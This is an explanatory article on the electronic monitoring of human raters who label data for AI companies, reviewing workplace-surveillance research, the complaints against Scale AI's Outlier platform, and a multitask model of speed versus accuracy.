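# What electronic surveillance of workers teaches about monitoring human raters of AI

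## How are workers and AI raters monitored electronically?

Electronic performance monitoring (EPM) is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly among office, call-centre and factory workers. The people whom AI companies pay to label data and judge what AI models write are a newer group of workers who are also monitored this way. The word "rater" here covers all of these workers, whom companies call annotators, labelers, contributors or experts.

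A supervisor can count the boxes a worker packs, but a company that buys ratings often has no quick way to tell a careful judgment from a careless one. So companies track other things, such as the time a rater took, mouse activity, or whether the answer matched someone else's. It is much less clear whether this makes the judgments more reliable or just quicker, and much of the evidence comes from other jobs.

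### Four features of monitoring

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, classifies electronic performance monitoring (EPM) by four features. Researchers used to treat EPM as simply present or absent, which grouped police body cameras with software that reads private e-mail.

Purpose is the reason the employer gives for monitoring. It may be to judge performance and reward or punish it, to help people learn, or to document events and keep people safe. Some employers give no reason, and Ravid and colleagues put these cases in a separate category, "Surveillance EPM". Body cameras on police officers are an example of monitoring for safety. If a police chief began to rank officers by the same footage, the purpose would become judging performance.

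Invasiveness is how far monitoring intrudes on a person's privacy or freedom to act. It depends partly on how much the employer records, whether the data identify one person or only a team, and what is monitored. Monitoring thoughts, feelings and bodily states is the most invasive, followed by the body and its location, then task performance, such as typing speed. A hospital that tracks its nurses by GPS therefore falls in the middle. Monitoring is less invasive when employers limit who may see the data or let workers decide when it runs.

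Synchronicity describes when data are collected and when they are fed back to workers. For example, a factory can track its workers continuously with radio tags but show them the results only once a month.

Transparency is how much workers know about the monitoring. An office that tells workers it logs their e-mail, but not who reads the logs or why, is well short of full transparency.

### What raters do and where their judgments go

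The oldest rating task is labelling, such as marking the pedestrians in a street scene or deciding whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as clothing. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes the large workforce that does such general tasks, sometimes for about $2 an hour in Kenya, from the doctors, lawyers and other specialists who check material in their own field. Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

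Much of the newer rating work concerns chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who spent about five hours a day for three days validating and comparing pairs of answers. Other workers check an answer's facts or look for harmful outputs. A rater whose task is to find faults, often rare ones, is a reviewer. Workers also write rubrics, which are checklists for scoring an answer. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which excerpts a feature from The Verge, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the ideal response to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that defined that response.

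Comparisons enter training in two steps. Each one becomes a record of the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and a collection of such records is preference data. From these data the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would pick. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

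P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the raters' habits end up in a product they may never use.

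The formula also shows roughly how careless rating affects the reward model. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A 88% of the time, but three in ten judgments are coin flips. A now wins only 77% of comparisons, and the reward model infers a lead of about 1.2 points instead of 2. This weakens the signal but doesn't change which answer is favored, and more data can largely make up for it. If hurried raters simply pick the longer answer, the problem is worse, because the reward model learns to favor length and more data of the same kind reinforces that.

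AI models now do much of the simple comparing. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from 2022, used a model's comparisons instead of people's to train for harmlessness, though people still judged helpfulness. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians helped write the scoring criteria and a model did the grading. The leading labs do not publish what share of judgments still comes from people in 2026, so it is hard to say. Hiring suggests that human work has shifted more than it has disappeared. Mercor, a marketplace that recruits experts for AI labs, promises engineers in its notice *Software Expert (Operating System) is no longer accepting applications* that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". A careless rubric may do more harm than a careless comparison, since an AI judge can apply it thousands of times.

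### Why the buyer watches

Economists would call the rater an agent and the company that pays a principal. The principal wants careful work but cannot fully see how much care the agent takes. Suppose a rater paid by the task can make a comparison properly in six minutes or click through it in one. If the rater's time is worth $30 an hour, clicking through saves $2.50. If checks catch a careless answer one time in twenty, the risk outweighs the saving only when getting caught costs the rater more than $50. The principal can catch careless work more often or penalize it more heavily, and rating platforms do both. Neither helps much if the checks measure something that has little to do with care. Often, an AI lab buys ratings from a platform, which in turn pays the raters. The platform is then an agent too, and it may monitor raters partly to assure the lab that its bills are honest, rather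 than to get better judgments.

### Five ways of monitoring raters

**Task timers** record how long a rater spends on a task. Privacy International reports that workers in Venezuela and Colombia have described strict timers that often left no time for a bathroom break. MIT Technology Review opened an account on Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, and found a timer with no clear deadline and no apparent way to pause it. A rater who runs out of time can lose the task, which goes back into the pool for other raters. Some rating companies instead set an average estimated time (AET) for each kind of task and compare the rater's time with it.

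**Activity traces** are records of keystrokes, mouse movements, screens or time on a page. Mercor has published an unusually plain account of how it uses them. Its experts use a desktop program, Insightful, which logs their time, takes a small number of screenshots per hour while the timer runs, and gathers other "activity signals". Mercor looks for long idle periods, time spent on unrelated things, simulated activity, work by someone other than the person hired, and forbidden use of AI tools. If an expert breaks the rules, Mercor can cut or reverse pay for the affected work. It can remove experts from the project for repeated or severe violations, and in the most serious cases it may suspend their access to the platform.

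Most of these checks concern hours and identity, and they are weaker evidence about whether a rater is thinking. Mercor treats long stretches of low activity as a possible sign of inflated hours, but someone reading a long answer carefully also types very little. The company wants to catch work that lacks "genuine effort or reasoning" too, but it is not obvious how a few screenshots an hour would reveal that. The monitoring is, however, used for billing. According to Insightful's own account of the partnership, Mercor's engineers collect activity data alongside task outputs and feed them into client invoicing.

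The experts see less of the system than the clients do. Josh Dzieza, who spoke to dozens of them for The Verge, describes each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" in a passage quoted by Longreads. The recordings can also leak. After a data breach at Mercor, contractors and others filed at least seven class actions, alleging that the exposed material included screenshots of workers' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting from April 2026. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients. Hausfeld, one of the law firms involved, traces the screenshots to Insightful in *Mercor Data Breach* and describes the devices as personal. These are plaintiffs' claims, though Mercor's own policy confirms that the program takes screenshots.

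**Gold questions** are tasks with a known answer. The platform mixes them, unmarked, with ordinary tasks and records how many the rater gets right. A rater who falls below the required score typically loses access to the project, and the platform may discard the rest of their work or refuse to pay for it. Unlike a timer, a gold question tests the rater's judgment, but only on tasks that somebody has already solved.

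Platforms can measure **agreement with other raters** without knowing the correct answer. The platform gives the same task to several people and records how often each person agrees with the others. Platforms can use such scores to decide who gets work. Privacy International describes allocation algorithms that use performance measures to determine which tasks a worker may claim, and it cites an investigation by the research project Fairwork in which none of the platforms examined told workers how allocation worked. A rater who often disagrees may well be careless, but the other raters may all have missed something.

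**Audits by senior reviewers** are the most expensive method. The reviewer scores a sample of finished tasks and may send some back with comments. The recorded grade, perhaps with reasons, can affect the rater's pay, promotion to better projects or removal. Martisiute's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* interprets the terms of Outlier, Scale AI's platform for expert raters, to mean that it pays only after verifying the work, may withhold pay, and may close accounts without notice. Audits are the only method here in which a person looks at both the particular judgment and the material behind it. How much an audit catches depends on the size of the sample and the care taken by the auditor, who may also be timed.

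A timer on the screen is synchronous and at least partly transparent, while an audit happens after the work is done. Gold questions require some secrecy, because a rater who can spot them can try hard only on those. But a platform can tell raters that it uses gold questions without revealing which ones they are.

### The complaints against Outlier

The most detailed public dispute about monitoring raters began on 27 October 2026, when noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's data protection law. According to noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, and Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker; two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France,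 Italy and the Netherlands. No single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

The first grievance is the use of trackers. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, in the Dutch case, a recording of a worker's network traffic made on 22 May 2026 showed data going to trackers linked to Google, LinkedIn, Fullstory and several other services. The French complainant alleges that Fullstory, a service that analyses how people use websites, logged cursor movements and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds. Reuters, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), counted up to 19 trackers in the filings. It also reported that DiPLab, a Paris research collective,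 found that the resulting file could be turned back into a video of the whole work session.

The privacy company Ghostery's tracker statistics provide some independent evidence of the trackers, listing Segment on about 88% of pages on *outlier.ai* and Fullstory on about 51%. These figures cover the whole site, so they don't show what ran on the pages where people rate.

The noyb complaints also object to the identity checks, for which workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification firm called Persona. The complainants call the checks invasive and say Outlier repeats them without explanation. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does disclose that the company and its service providers may collect selfies, identity documents and recordings at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", and that they may keep the verification data for up to two years after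 a worker's last interaction with the service. Scale AI has a real problem with the sale of worker accounts, which gold questions would not detect. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found the trade through a messaging group with about 1,000 members and, posing as a buyer, paid $70 for what the seller called a European Outlier account.

The remaining grievance is that four workers asked for their personal data and, noyb alleges, got no answer.

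Scale AI rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that they require workers' consent, EconoTimes reports. The company said it uses them to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It also described a separate tool, which workers opt into and switch on themselves, that records time and screen activity on some projects.

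That separate tool is closer to performance monitoring than an advertising tracker is, and more is known about its consequences. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the notice that Scale AI issued for the tool in August 2026. The tool captures the screen about once a minute and can sometimes record video. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single capture. Workers may refuse the tool, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice is also hard to reconcile with the company's public reply, because it gives Scale AI's "legitimate interests", and expressly not consent, as the legal ground for screen monitoring. The disputed web trackers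 are a separate system under separate rules, and none of this shows what they collect.

By early November 2026 no regulator had ruled on the complaints, and noyb had given no date for a decision. It has asked for an investigation and possibly fines. The outcome will depend on data protection law, so even a clear ruling would not settle whether a replay of someone's screen can show how carefully they judged.

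### How to read a correlation

Research on EPM often reports results as correlations. A correlation, written r, measures the strength and direction of the linear relation between two things on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when the two tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relation.

Most correlations in this field are small numbers that are easier to understand as differences between groups. Ravid and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. In the 21 studies that compared stress in monitored and unmonitored people, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19 after a correction for imprecise measurement. For groups of equal size, the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts a correlation into the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. Here d is about 0.39, so the average monitored person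 is more stressed than roughly 65% of unmonitored people, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated. This is a real difference, but many monitored people are still relaxed.

The 95% confidence interval around that 0.19 runs from 0.15 to 0.23. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true average in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the research. This one is narrow, so the studies estimate the average fairly precisely. Monitoring has a larger correlation, 0.34, with the feeling that one's privacy has been invaded, but that figure comes from only four studies and its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The average effect is probably above zero, but it could be anything from trivial to very large. For job satisfaction, the correlation is −0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.08. Because this interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no average effect. They do not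 prove that there is none, but they make a large one unlikely.

Because an average can hide variation, Ravid and colleagues also give an 80% credibility interval, which estimates the range that holds the middle 80% of true correlations across different settings. For monitoring and satisfaction, it runs from −0.20 to 0.16. Monitoring seems to go with lower satisfaction in some workplaces and higher satisfaction in others, as one would expect if its effect depends on how the employer designs it.

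A correlation also does not show what causes what. Employers may install monitoring where work is already going badly, so monitored workers would look worse even if the monitoring had no effect. Experiments that randomly choose whom to monitor avoid this problem, but many use short tasks with little at stake, whereas a rater can lose their income.

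## Does electronic monitoring make people work faster or better?

Two groups of researchers have combined the results of decades of studies, and neither found that monitored people get more done or do better work on average. Both found that monitored people are more stressed. But the effect on performance varies widely. Hospital staff cleaned their hands far more often once an electronic badge recorded it, while the best salespeople at a Chinese supplier sold less once the company tracked them by GPS. Whether monitoring would help raters depends on why it works in some jobs and whether rating is similar to those jobs.

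### The two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, screened almost 9,000 search results and kept 63 studies, with 70 separate samples. Some were experiments that monitored some people and not others. Others compared workplaces with and without monitoring, or asked workers how much they were monitored and checked whether their answers correlated with outcomes such as stress.

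The pooled results cover four outcomes. One is counterproductive work behavior, which means voluntary acts against an organisation's rules or interests, such as theft, cheating or deliberate slowness.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
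| Counterproductive work behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The interval for performance is narrow, which suggests that any average effect is small. Even if the true average were at the top of the interval, the average monitored person would outperform only about 52% of unmonitored people. The average monitored person is more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored people. The figure for counterproductive behavior is less reliable because it comes from only 11 samples and from workers' reports about themselves or their coworkers. It could mean either that monitoring provokes misconduct or that employers monitor more where misconduct is common.

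Siegel and colleagues analyzed quantity and quality of work separately and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with each. The interval is wider for quality (−0.12 to 0.10) than for quantity (−0.08 to 0.07) because fewer samples included a measure of quality. These results make it unlikely that monitoring has a large average trade-off, in which people work faster but more sloppily and the two effects cancel out. They are weaker evidence about jobs in which the employer counts and rewards only speed, because very few of the samples combined monitoring with a performance target.

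*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) included more studies, with 94 samples and 23,461 people. It also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found more stress whatever form the monitoring took.

Their preliminary version from 2020, with 73 samples, was a little more encouraging for employers. In 26 studies of task performance, or how well people do the core tasks of a job, Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.19. That would put the average monitored worker ahead of about 59% of unmonitored workers. The gain seems to have come mainly from 11 studies that monitored the person, for example by video or GPS, where the correlation was 0.19. In 16 studies that monitored the task itself, for example through typing speed, it was 0.01. On a broader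 measure that also included learning and behavior such as helping colleagues, the overall correlation was 0.05 and the interval included zero. It would be unwise to rely on the earlier figure, because the published version, with 21 more samples, does not support a general gain.

The two groups searched much of the same literature and probably included many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

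### What an average near zero can hide

If monitoring raised output by 10% in half of all workplaces and lowered it by 10% in the other half, the average effect would be zero, even though monitoring changed output in every workplace.

The real spread is probably smaller than that, but it exists. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If these correlations follow a bell curve, the middle 80% run from about −0.14 to 0.12. The average monitored person would do better than 39% of unmonitored people at the bottom of this range and 60% at the top. The preliminary analysis by Ravid and colleagues gives a higher range for task performance, from −0.12 to 0.26. An employer would care about differences of this size, but neither group could establish what causes them.

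Part of the difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from laboratories. Of the 32 samples in which Siegel and colleagues could measure performance, 24 came from laboratories. In one experiment they mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes; in another, students folded as many paper planes as they could. Such an experiment can show how people respond to being watched for five minutes, but not whether, over time, they get used to it, resent it or work out which numbers the boss looks at.

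The eight field samples include 7,417 of the 9,497 people. The correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04 in these samples, compared with −0.03 in the laboratory, but the interval for the field result runs from −0.03 to 0.11, so this is at most a hint that monitoring works slightly better in real jobs. Many of the workplaces were call centres, where the work is highly standardised. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, before most of the software that rating companies now use.

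Field studies have a different weakness because employers rarely introduce monitoring on its own. It often comes with performance pay, targets, or a redesign that makes the work simpler and easier to measure. Output may then rise because of the pay or fall because the job is duller, rather than because of the monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found no studies that examined which of these measures accompany monitoring. These effects are especially hard to separate for raters, because the record of what they did can also be used to determine whether they get paid and get more work.

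Monitoring may also have opposing effects on the same person. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review for the 2025 volume of the *Annual Review of Organizational Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, König (2024) concludes that the overall effect on performance appears neutral, while workers' strain and attitudes to the job get slightly worse. König, who also co-wrote the 2022 meta-analysis, suggests that the effects may be small because opposing ones mask each other, which statisticians call suppression.

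Liu, Zhou and Nian tested a version of this idea in an online experiment with 240 people, a survey of 224 workers, and a ten-day study in which 96 workers supplied 612 daily reports. They argue that monitoring makes people feel that their employer treats them as objects. In their account, this feeling produces both hostility, which is associated with rudeness and worse performance, and an urge to do something about the situation, which is associated with better performance. Their studies support both paths. The harmful path was weaker among employees who had negotiated personal opportunities to learn and develop, but few freelance raters are in a position to do that. Only the first study was an experiment, so most of this evidence shows that the steps are correlated, not that each causes the next.

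König told Scientific American (*Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, 2026) that workers may briefly improve under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines. The review cites, as an example, growing evidence that body cameras do not change police officers' behavior much over the long term. If so, a study's result depends partly on when the researchers stop measuring.

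### Being watched on easy and difficult tasks

One explanation for the mixed results is social facilitation, in which people tend to do better at practised tasks when someone is watching, and worse at difficult or unfamiliar ones. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that an audience makes people more aroused, and that arousal makes them more likely to give whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right when they know the task well, but often wrong when they don't.

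In 1995, Aiello and Kolb tested whether electronic monitoring affects performance the way an audience does. People entered data in a laboratory, with or without electronic monitoring. They worked alone, alongside others without interacting, or in a close-knit group. Among highly skilled typists, those who were monitored keyed more entries than those who were not. Among low-skilled typists, those who were monitored keyed fewer. Unmonitored people and members of close-knit groups felt the least stress.

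Anyone who averaged over both kinds of typist could easily miss this. Siegel and colleagues cite the experiment as one that found no positive link between monitoring and performance.

Some rating work is close to skilled typing. A person who has drawn boxes around pedestrians for a year has a reliable routine, and monitoring might speed it up. Comparing two long answers about tax law, checking a proof, or looking for a rare fault in a piece of code is harder. The material changes each time, and the instructions often do too, so even an experienced rater may be something of a beginner on a new project. Most of the work that AI companies still need people for is probably of this harder kind, because models have taken over many of the simple comparisons.

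If Zajonc's mechanism applies to rating, a watched rater facing a hard comparison would fall back on the easiest response, such as choosing the longer or more tidily formatted answer, and reward models learn that kind of habit. This is an extrapolation from data entry, however. Aiello and Kolb compared more and less skilled people on a single task, rather than easy tasks with hard ones, and they counted entries rather than judgments.

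### An experiment with online freelancers

The experiment with the setting closest to AI rating took place on Upwork, where companies hire freelancers for remote work. Kala and Lyons (2025, *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*) randomised both the surveillance and the reason given for it. They hired 434 people, according to the University of California San Diego's account of the study (Clark, *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*).

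The workers did data entry, at first under software that took a screenshot and summarised their activity every ten minutes, similar to the monitoring of Mercor's experts. After two hours, the researchers counted how many cells each person had filled in correctly, divided the workers into a more productive and a less productive half, and told everyone how they had done. They then randomly assigned the workers to different conditions for the remaining six hours.

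In the less productive half, the researchers told a third of the workers that they had to keep the software on because their output had been disappointing. Another third also heard that their output had been disappointing and had to keep the software on, but the researchers did not present one as the reason for the other. The rest could turn it off. In the more productive half, the researchers told a third that they could turn the software off because they had worked well. Another third could turn it off but were not given that reason, and the rest had to keep it on.

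On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance, but there were large differences among both less and more productive workers. Less productive workers who had to stay under surveillance without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. More productive workers who could switch it off without an explanation also produced about 17% less than those who stayed under surveillance.

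Much as in the typing experiment, weaker workers produced less under surveillance and stronger ones produced more when nobody gave a reason. But social facilitation can't fully explain the results, because the reason also mattered. Scientific American reports that the more productive workers' output did not fall when they learned that they had earned the right to work unwatched. The software was also off for those who got no reason, so its absence alone cannot explain why their output fell. Kala and Lyons attribute the drop to the missing explanation. Freelancers whose client suddenly stops watching may wonder whether the client still cares about the work, though that is a guess.

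The better workers did not treat freedom from surveillance as a reward. Clark reports that it did not raise their job satisfaction and that they wanted more pay.

The design is strong because the researchers randomly assigned the conditions in a real online job. The 17% figures are less certain than they look, because 434 people split among six groups is only about 72 per group. The job was also short, and the researchers could check every cell against a correct value. A rating company usually can't check ratings this way, so if its monitoring made some people 17% better and others 17% worse, it might not notice either change.

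Screenshots can also go unviewed, and workers may know it. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) studied remote workers in Kenya whose task had several parts, only some of which earned money directly. They kept the pay and the monitoring technology the same but made it more obvious to workers that the person monitoring them was active. Performance improved on the parts that earned nothing directly. For raters, this counts in favor of audits that come back with comments, which show that somebody has read the work, over recordings that may never be viewed.

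### Hand-washing in hospitals

The largest gain from monitoring in any of these studies comes from hospitals, where staff often clean their hands less than half the times they should. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 units in 42 hospitals where caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitizer dispenser. Because the units started using the system at different times over three years, the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from a general trend or a public hygiene campaign.

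UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that the dispensers were used an average of 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before tracking began. At launch this rose to 46, an increase of about 62%, while workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then began to fall. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of tracking, still far above the level before tracking.

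The badges increased compliance more in units that already complied better. Electronic monitoring seems to have strengthened an existing norm rather than created one.

Nine units later stopped tracking individuals. Because the dispensers still counted their own use, Staats and colleagues could see what happened next: hand-washing fell below its level before the badges. UCLA Anderson Review puts the drop in these units at 35 uses a day before the study to 28.4 afterwards. (That is also the figure it gives for all units before tracking, so one of the two may be a slip, but the researchers' own summary confirms the direction.)

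Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, explained this as crowding out, a loss of willing effort caused by being controlled or paid. On this view, caregivers first washed their hands because they thought it was right, then because they were being monitored, and had neither reason once the monitoring stopped. But Dai also said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the team lacked the data to examine the psychology. The nine units were also not chosen at random. A hospital that gives up on a tracking system may have other problems that affect hygiene, such as a change of management or a staff shortage.

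Even so, the result is a reason to doubt any plan to monitor raters closely at first and relax later. If crowding out caused it, raters may become less careful once the tracking stops, possibly even less careful than when they started.

Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand hygiene from their meta-analysis because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behavior, whereas most work has many parts. This is a fair reason, and it also helps explain why the badges worked so well. Caregivers already know how to clean their hands, cleaning them more often is nearly always better, and a dispenser can record it. None of this is true when a rater decides which of two medical answers is more misleading.

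### Salespeople who already knew what they were doing

The effects of monitoring are less clear in sales work. Yingda Lu, Liqiang Huang, Brad Greenwood and Ioannis Bellos studied a Chinese company that supplies baby products to shops and employs hundreds of salespeople to visit the owners. George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they're being monitored?* (2025) reports that in 2019 the company issued phones that tracked the number and length of these visits by GPS, and told the sales teams about the tracking. A technical glitch delayed some people's phones. As long as the glitch had nothing to do with who sold well, the delay worked almost like an experiment.

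The salespeople with phones soon made more visits, stayed longer and did a wider range of things at each shop. The value of the goods they sold rose by about 4.75% over the average before tracking. The top performers also made more visits, but their sales fell. Their own routines had been successful, and the extra visits spread their effort over less profitable customers. Greenwood suggests that high performers try to guess what the company wants to see and do that instead of their job.

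This is the reverse of what happened to the typists and the hospital units, where the better performers gained most. The results probably differ because the salespeople had more choice in how they worked. A typist can only type faster or slower, and a nurse can use the dispenser or walk past it. A salesperson decides which shops to visit, how long to stay and what to do there, so monitoring can change which work they do as well as how much.

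Expert raters are more like the salespeople. A good one may read a prompt twice, spend ten minutes with a textbook, or return to a hard comparison after lunch. Some of this looks like idleness on a tracker. Raters who want to look busy will do less of it, and the work of those with the best habits can suffer most.

The supplier had an advantage over a company that buys ratings because it knew what each person sold. Without the sales figures, it would have seen its best people making more visits and concluded that the phones were a success. A rating platform that sees more activity and steadier hours often has no comparable measure of results, so it could make that mistake.

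### When monitoring has raised performance

The gains are clearest where the technology recorded exactly what the employer wanted and workers already knew how to do it. Hand-washing and data entry by skilled typists meet both conditions. Shop visits were a rougher measure of what the employer wanted. Tracking them worked for ordinary salespeople because they had been making too few, but failed for the best, who were already making enough. In the Upwork experiment, the software recorded presence and activity, and accurate output did not rise on average.

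Monitoring in a broader sense can also help people who are new to a job. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports a field experiment with new hires at a Chinese car maker that randomly varied signing bonuses and the intensity of monitoring. Bonuses led people to work longer hours and made them less likely to quit, but did not significantly improve performance. More monitoring improved performance, at least as managers judged it, but made workers more likely to quit. If closer monitoring affects raters the same way, a platform could get somewhat more diligent work from newcomers but lose raters once they have learned to do the work well.

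On this evidence, timers and screen recordings are unlikely to improve difficult judgments by themselves. They may help more with simple labelling, where the right response is familiar and someone can check it. Gold questions are more like the hospital badges, because they record whether the rater answered correctly.

A rating company could test monitoring on its own raters rather than rely on analogies with nurses and salespeople. It could switch off activity tracking for a random half of them, tell both halves why, and compare their accuracy on tasks that experts have already checked. The trial would have to be long, because the benefit of monitoring in the hospitals took 20 months to peak, and a study that ended then would have missed the decline that followed.

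## What happens to accuracy when speed is what gets measured?

A rating company can time a task to the second, but it cannot easily see how carefully the rater checked an answer's facts. If the company rewards only speed, the rater has a reason to check less carefully and work faster. Economists use the term "multitask problem" for this shift of effort toward the part of a job that an employer measures and rewards, and away from the other parts. Accuracy can then fall even though raters are working as hard as before, or harder.

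### A model of speed and checking

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the standard version of the problem. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not cover.

A small version of their model has a worker who divides effort between speed, s, and checking, c. The company pays b for each unit of speed. It pays nothing for checking, because it cannot observe it, but the worker values each unit of checking at m for its own sake, perhaps out of pride or interest in the subject. The worker chooses s and c to make this sum as large as possible:

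b·s + m·c − ½(s² + c²) − g·s·c

The first two terms are what the worker gains, and the rest measure how tiring the effort is. The squares make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. When g is positive, the final term makes the two kinds of effort compete, so a worker who is already rushing finds checking harder.

The worker adds speed until one more unit costs as much as it pays, and does the same with checking. Setting the derivative with respect to each kind of effort to zero gives two conditions:

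b = s + g·c

m = c + g·s

The second condition means that c = m − g·s, so each extra unit of speed displaces g units of checking. Substituting this into the first condition and solving gives:

s = (b − g·m) / (1 − g²)

c = (m − g·b) / (1 − g²)

With g = 0.5 and m = 1, the worker responds to higher pay for speed like this:

| Pay per unit of speed (b) | Speed (s) | Checking (c) | Total effort (s + c) |
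| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the rate doubles, the worker's speed triples and checking stops, even though total effort rises by half. A company that sees only the speed figures would conclude that the higher rate had worked very well.

How much the worker checks depends heavily on the worker's own motivation, m. If m were 1.5 instead of 1, a worker paid 1.5 for speed would put one unit of effort into speed and one into checking. If m fell to 0.75, the same worker would stop checking altogether. Crowding out, which may explain what happened when hospitals removed their hand-washing badges, could therefore make the multitask problem worse, because monitoring that makes people care less about the work lowers m while the reward for speed stays the same.

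According to the model, a company that cannot measure checking should weaken the reward for speed. Suppose an extra unit of speed and an extra unit of checking are each worth 2 to the company. If speed were all that mattered, the company and the worker together would do best with a pay rate of 2 per unit of speed. But each unit of speed displaces half a unit of checking, which is worth 1, so the best rate is 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula contains the same subtraction, and it lowers the rate further when the measure of speed is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay.

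In some cases they find that it is best not to reward speed. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract in their model pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing early. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and will divide it as the employer wishes. That is plausible for a salaried expert who likes the subject, but less so for an anonymous freelancer who also works on other platforms. In the worked example, a worker paid 0.5 or less for speed puts no effort into it, so a company that needs its ratings this month would have to pay something for speed.

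Another of their remedies is to split the work, giving easily measured tasks to some people and the rest to others. A platform could pay by the piece for simple labels and by the hour for difficult reviews. It can't split a single judgment that way, because the same person has to read the answer, check it and decide when to stop.

### Experiments on what people neglect

In the model, b is money, but people also respond to the prospect of being judged. Larson and Callahan compared monitored and unmonitored tasks in a 1990 experiment, and *The Effects of Monitoring Individual and Group Performance* (1995) examined why monitoring shifts effort between them. People worked in groups on two tasks for 90 minutes and were told to do as well as possible on both. When supervisors periodically looked at each person's output on one task, people produced more on that task and less on the other. When supervisors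 looked only at the group's output, people did equally well on both. Participants had noticed that a group total made it hard to compare individuals. A statistical analysis of the links between these measures supported the explanation that people shifted their effort because they were concerned about being evaluated.

This suggests that a platform can create a multitask problem without paying for speed, perhaps just by keeping a personal speed score that somebody might look at.

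Monitoring how much people do of one task can reduce both the quantity and the quality of their work on another. Brewer and Ridgway (1998), in *Effects of supervisory monitoring on productivity and quality of performance*, ran two experiments. In the first, people did two tasks while a supervisor monitored one or both. When the monitoring seemed to be about quantity, people did more of the monitored task, but they did less of the unmonitored one and did it worse. The second varied how much the monitoring emphasised quantity, and the effects were greatest when the emphasis was explicit. Monitoring made performance worse overall on a score that combined quantity and quality.

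Brewer and Ridgway think that people had changed their speed-accuracy criterion, the point at which someone decides they have looked long enough and responds. A rater has to make that decision every time they compare two long answers. A rater who stops earlier will finish more comparisons, but will be most likely to miss the faults that take longest to find.

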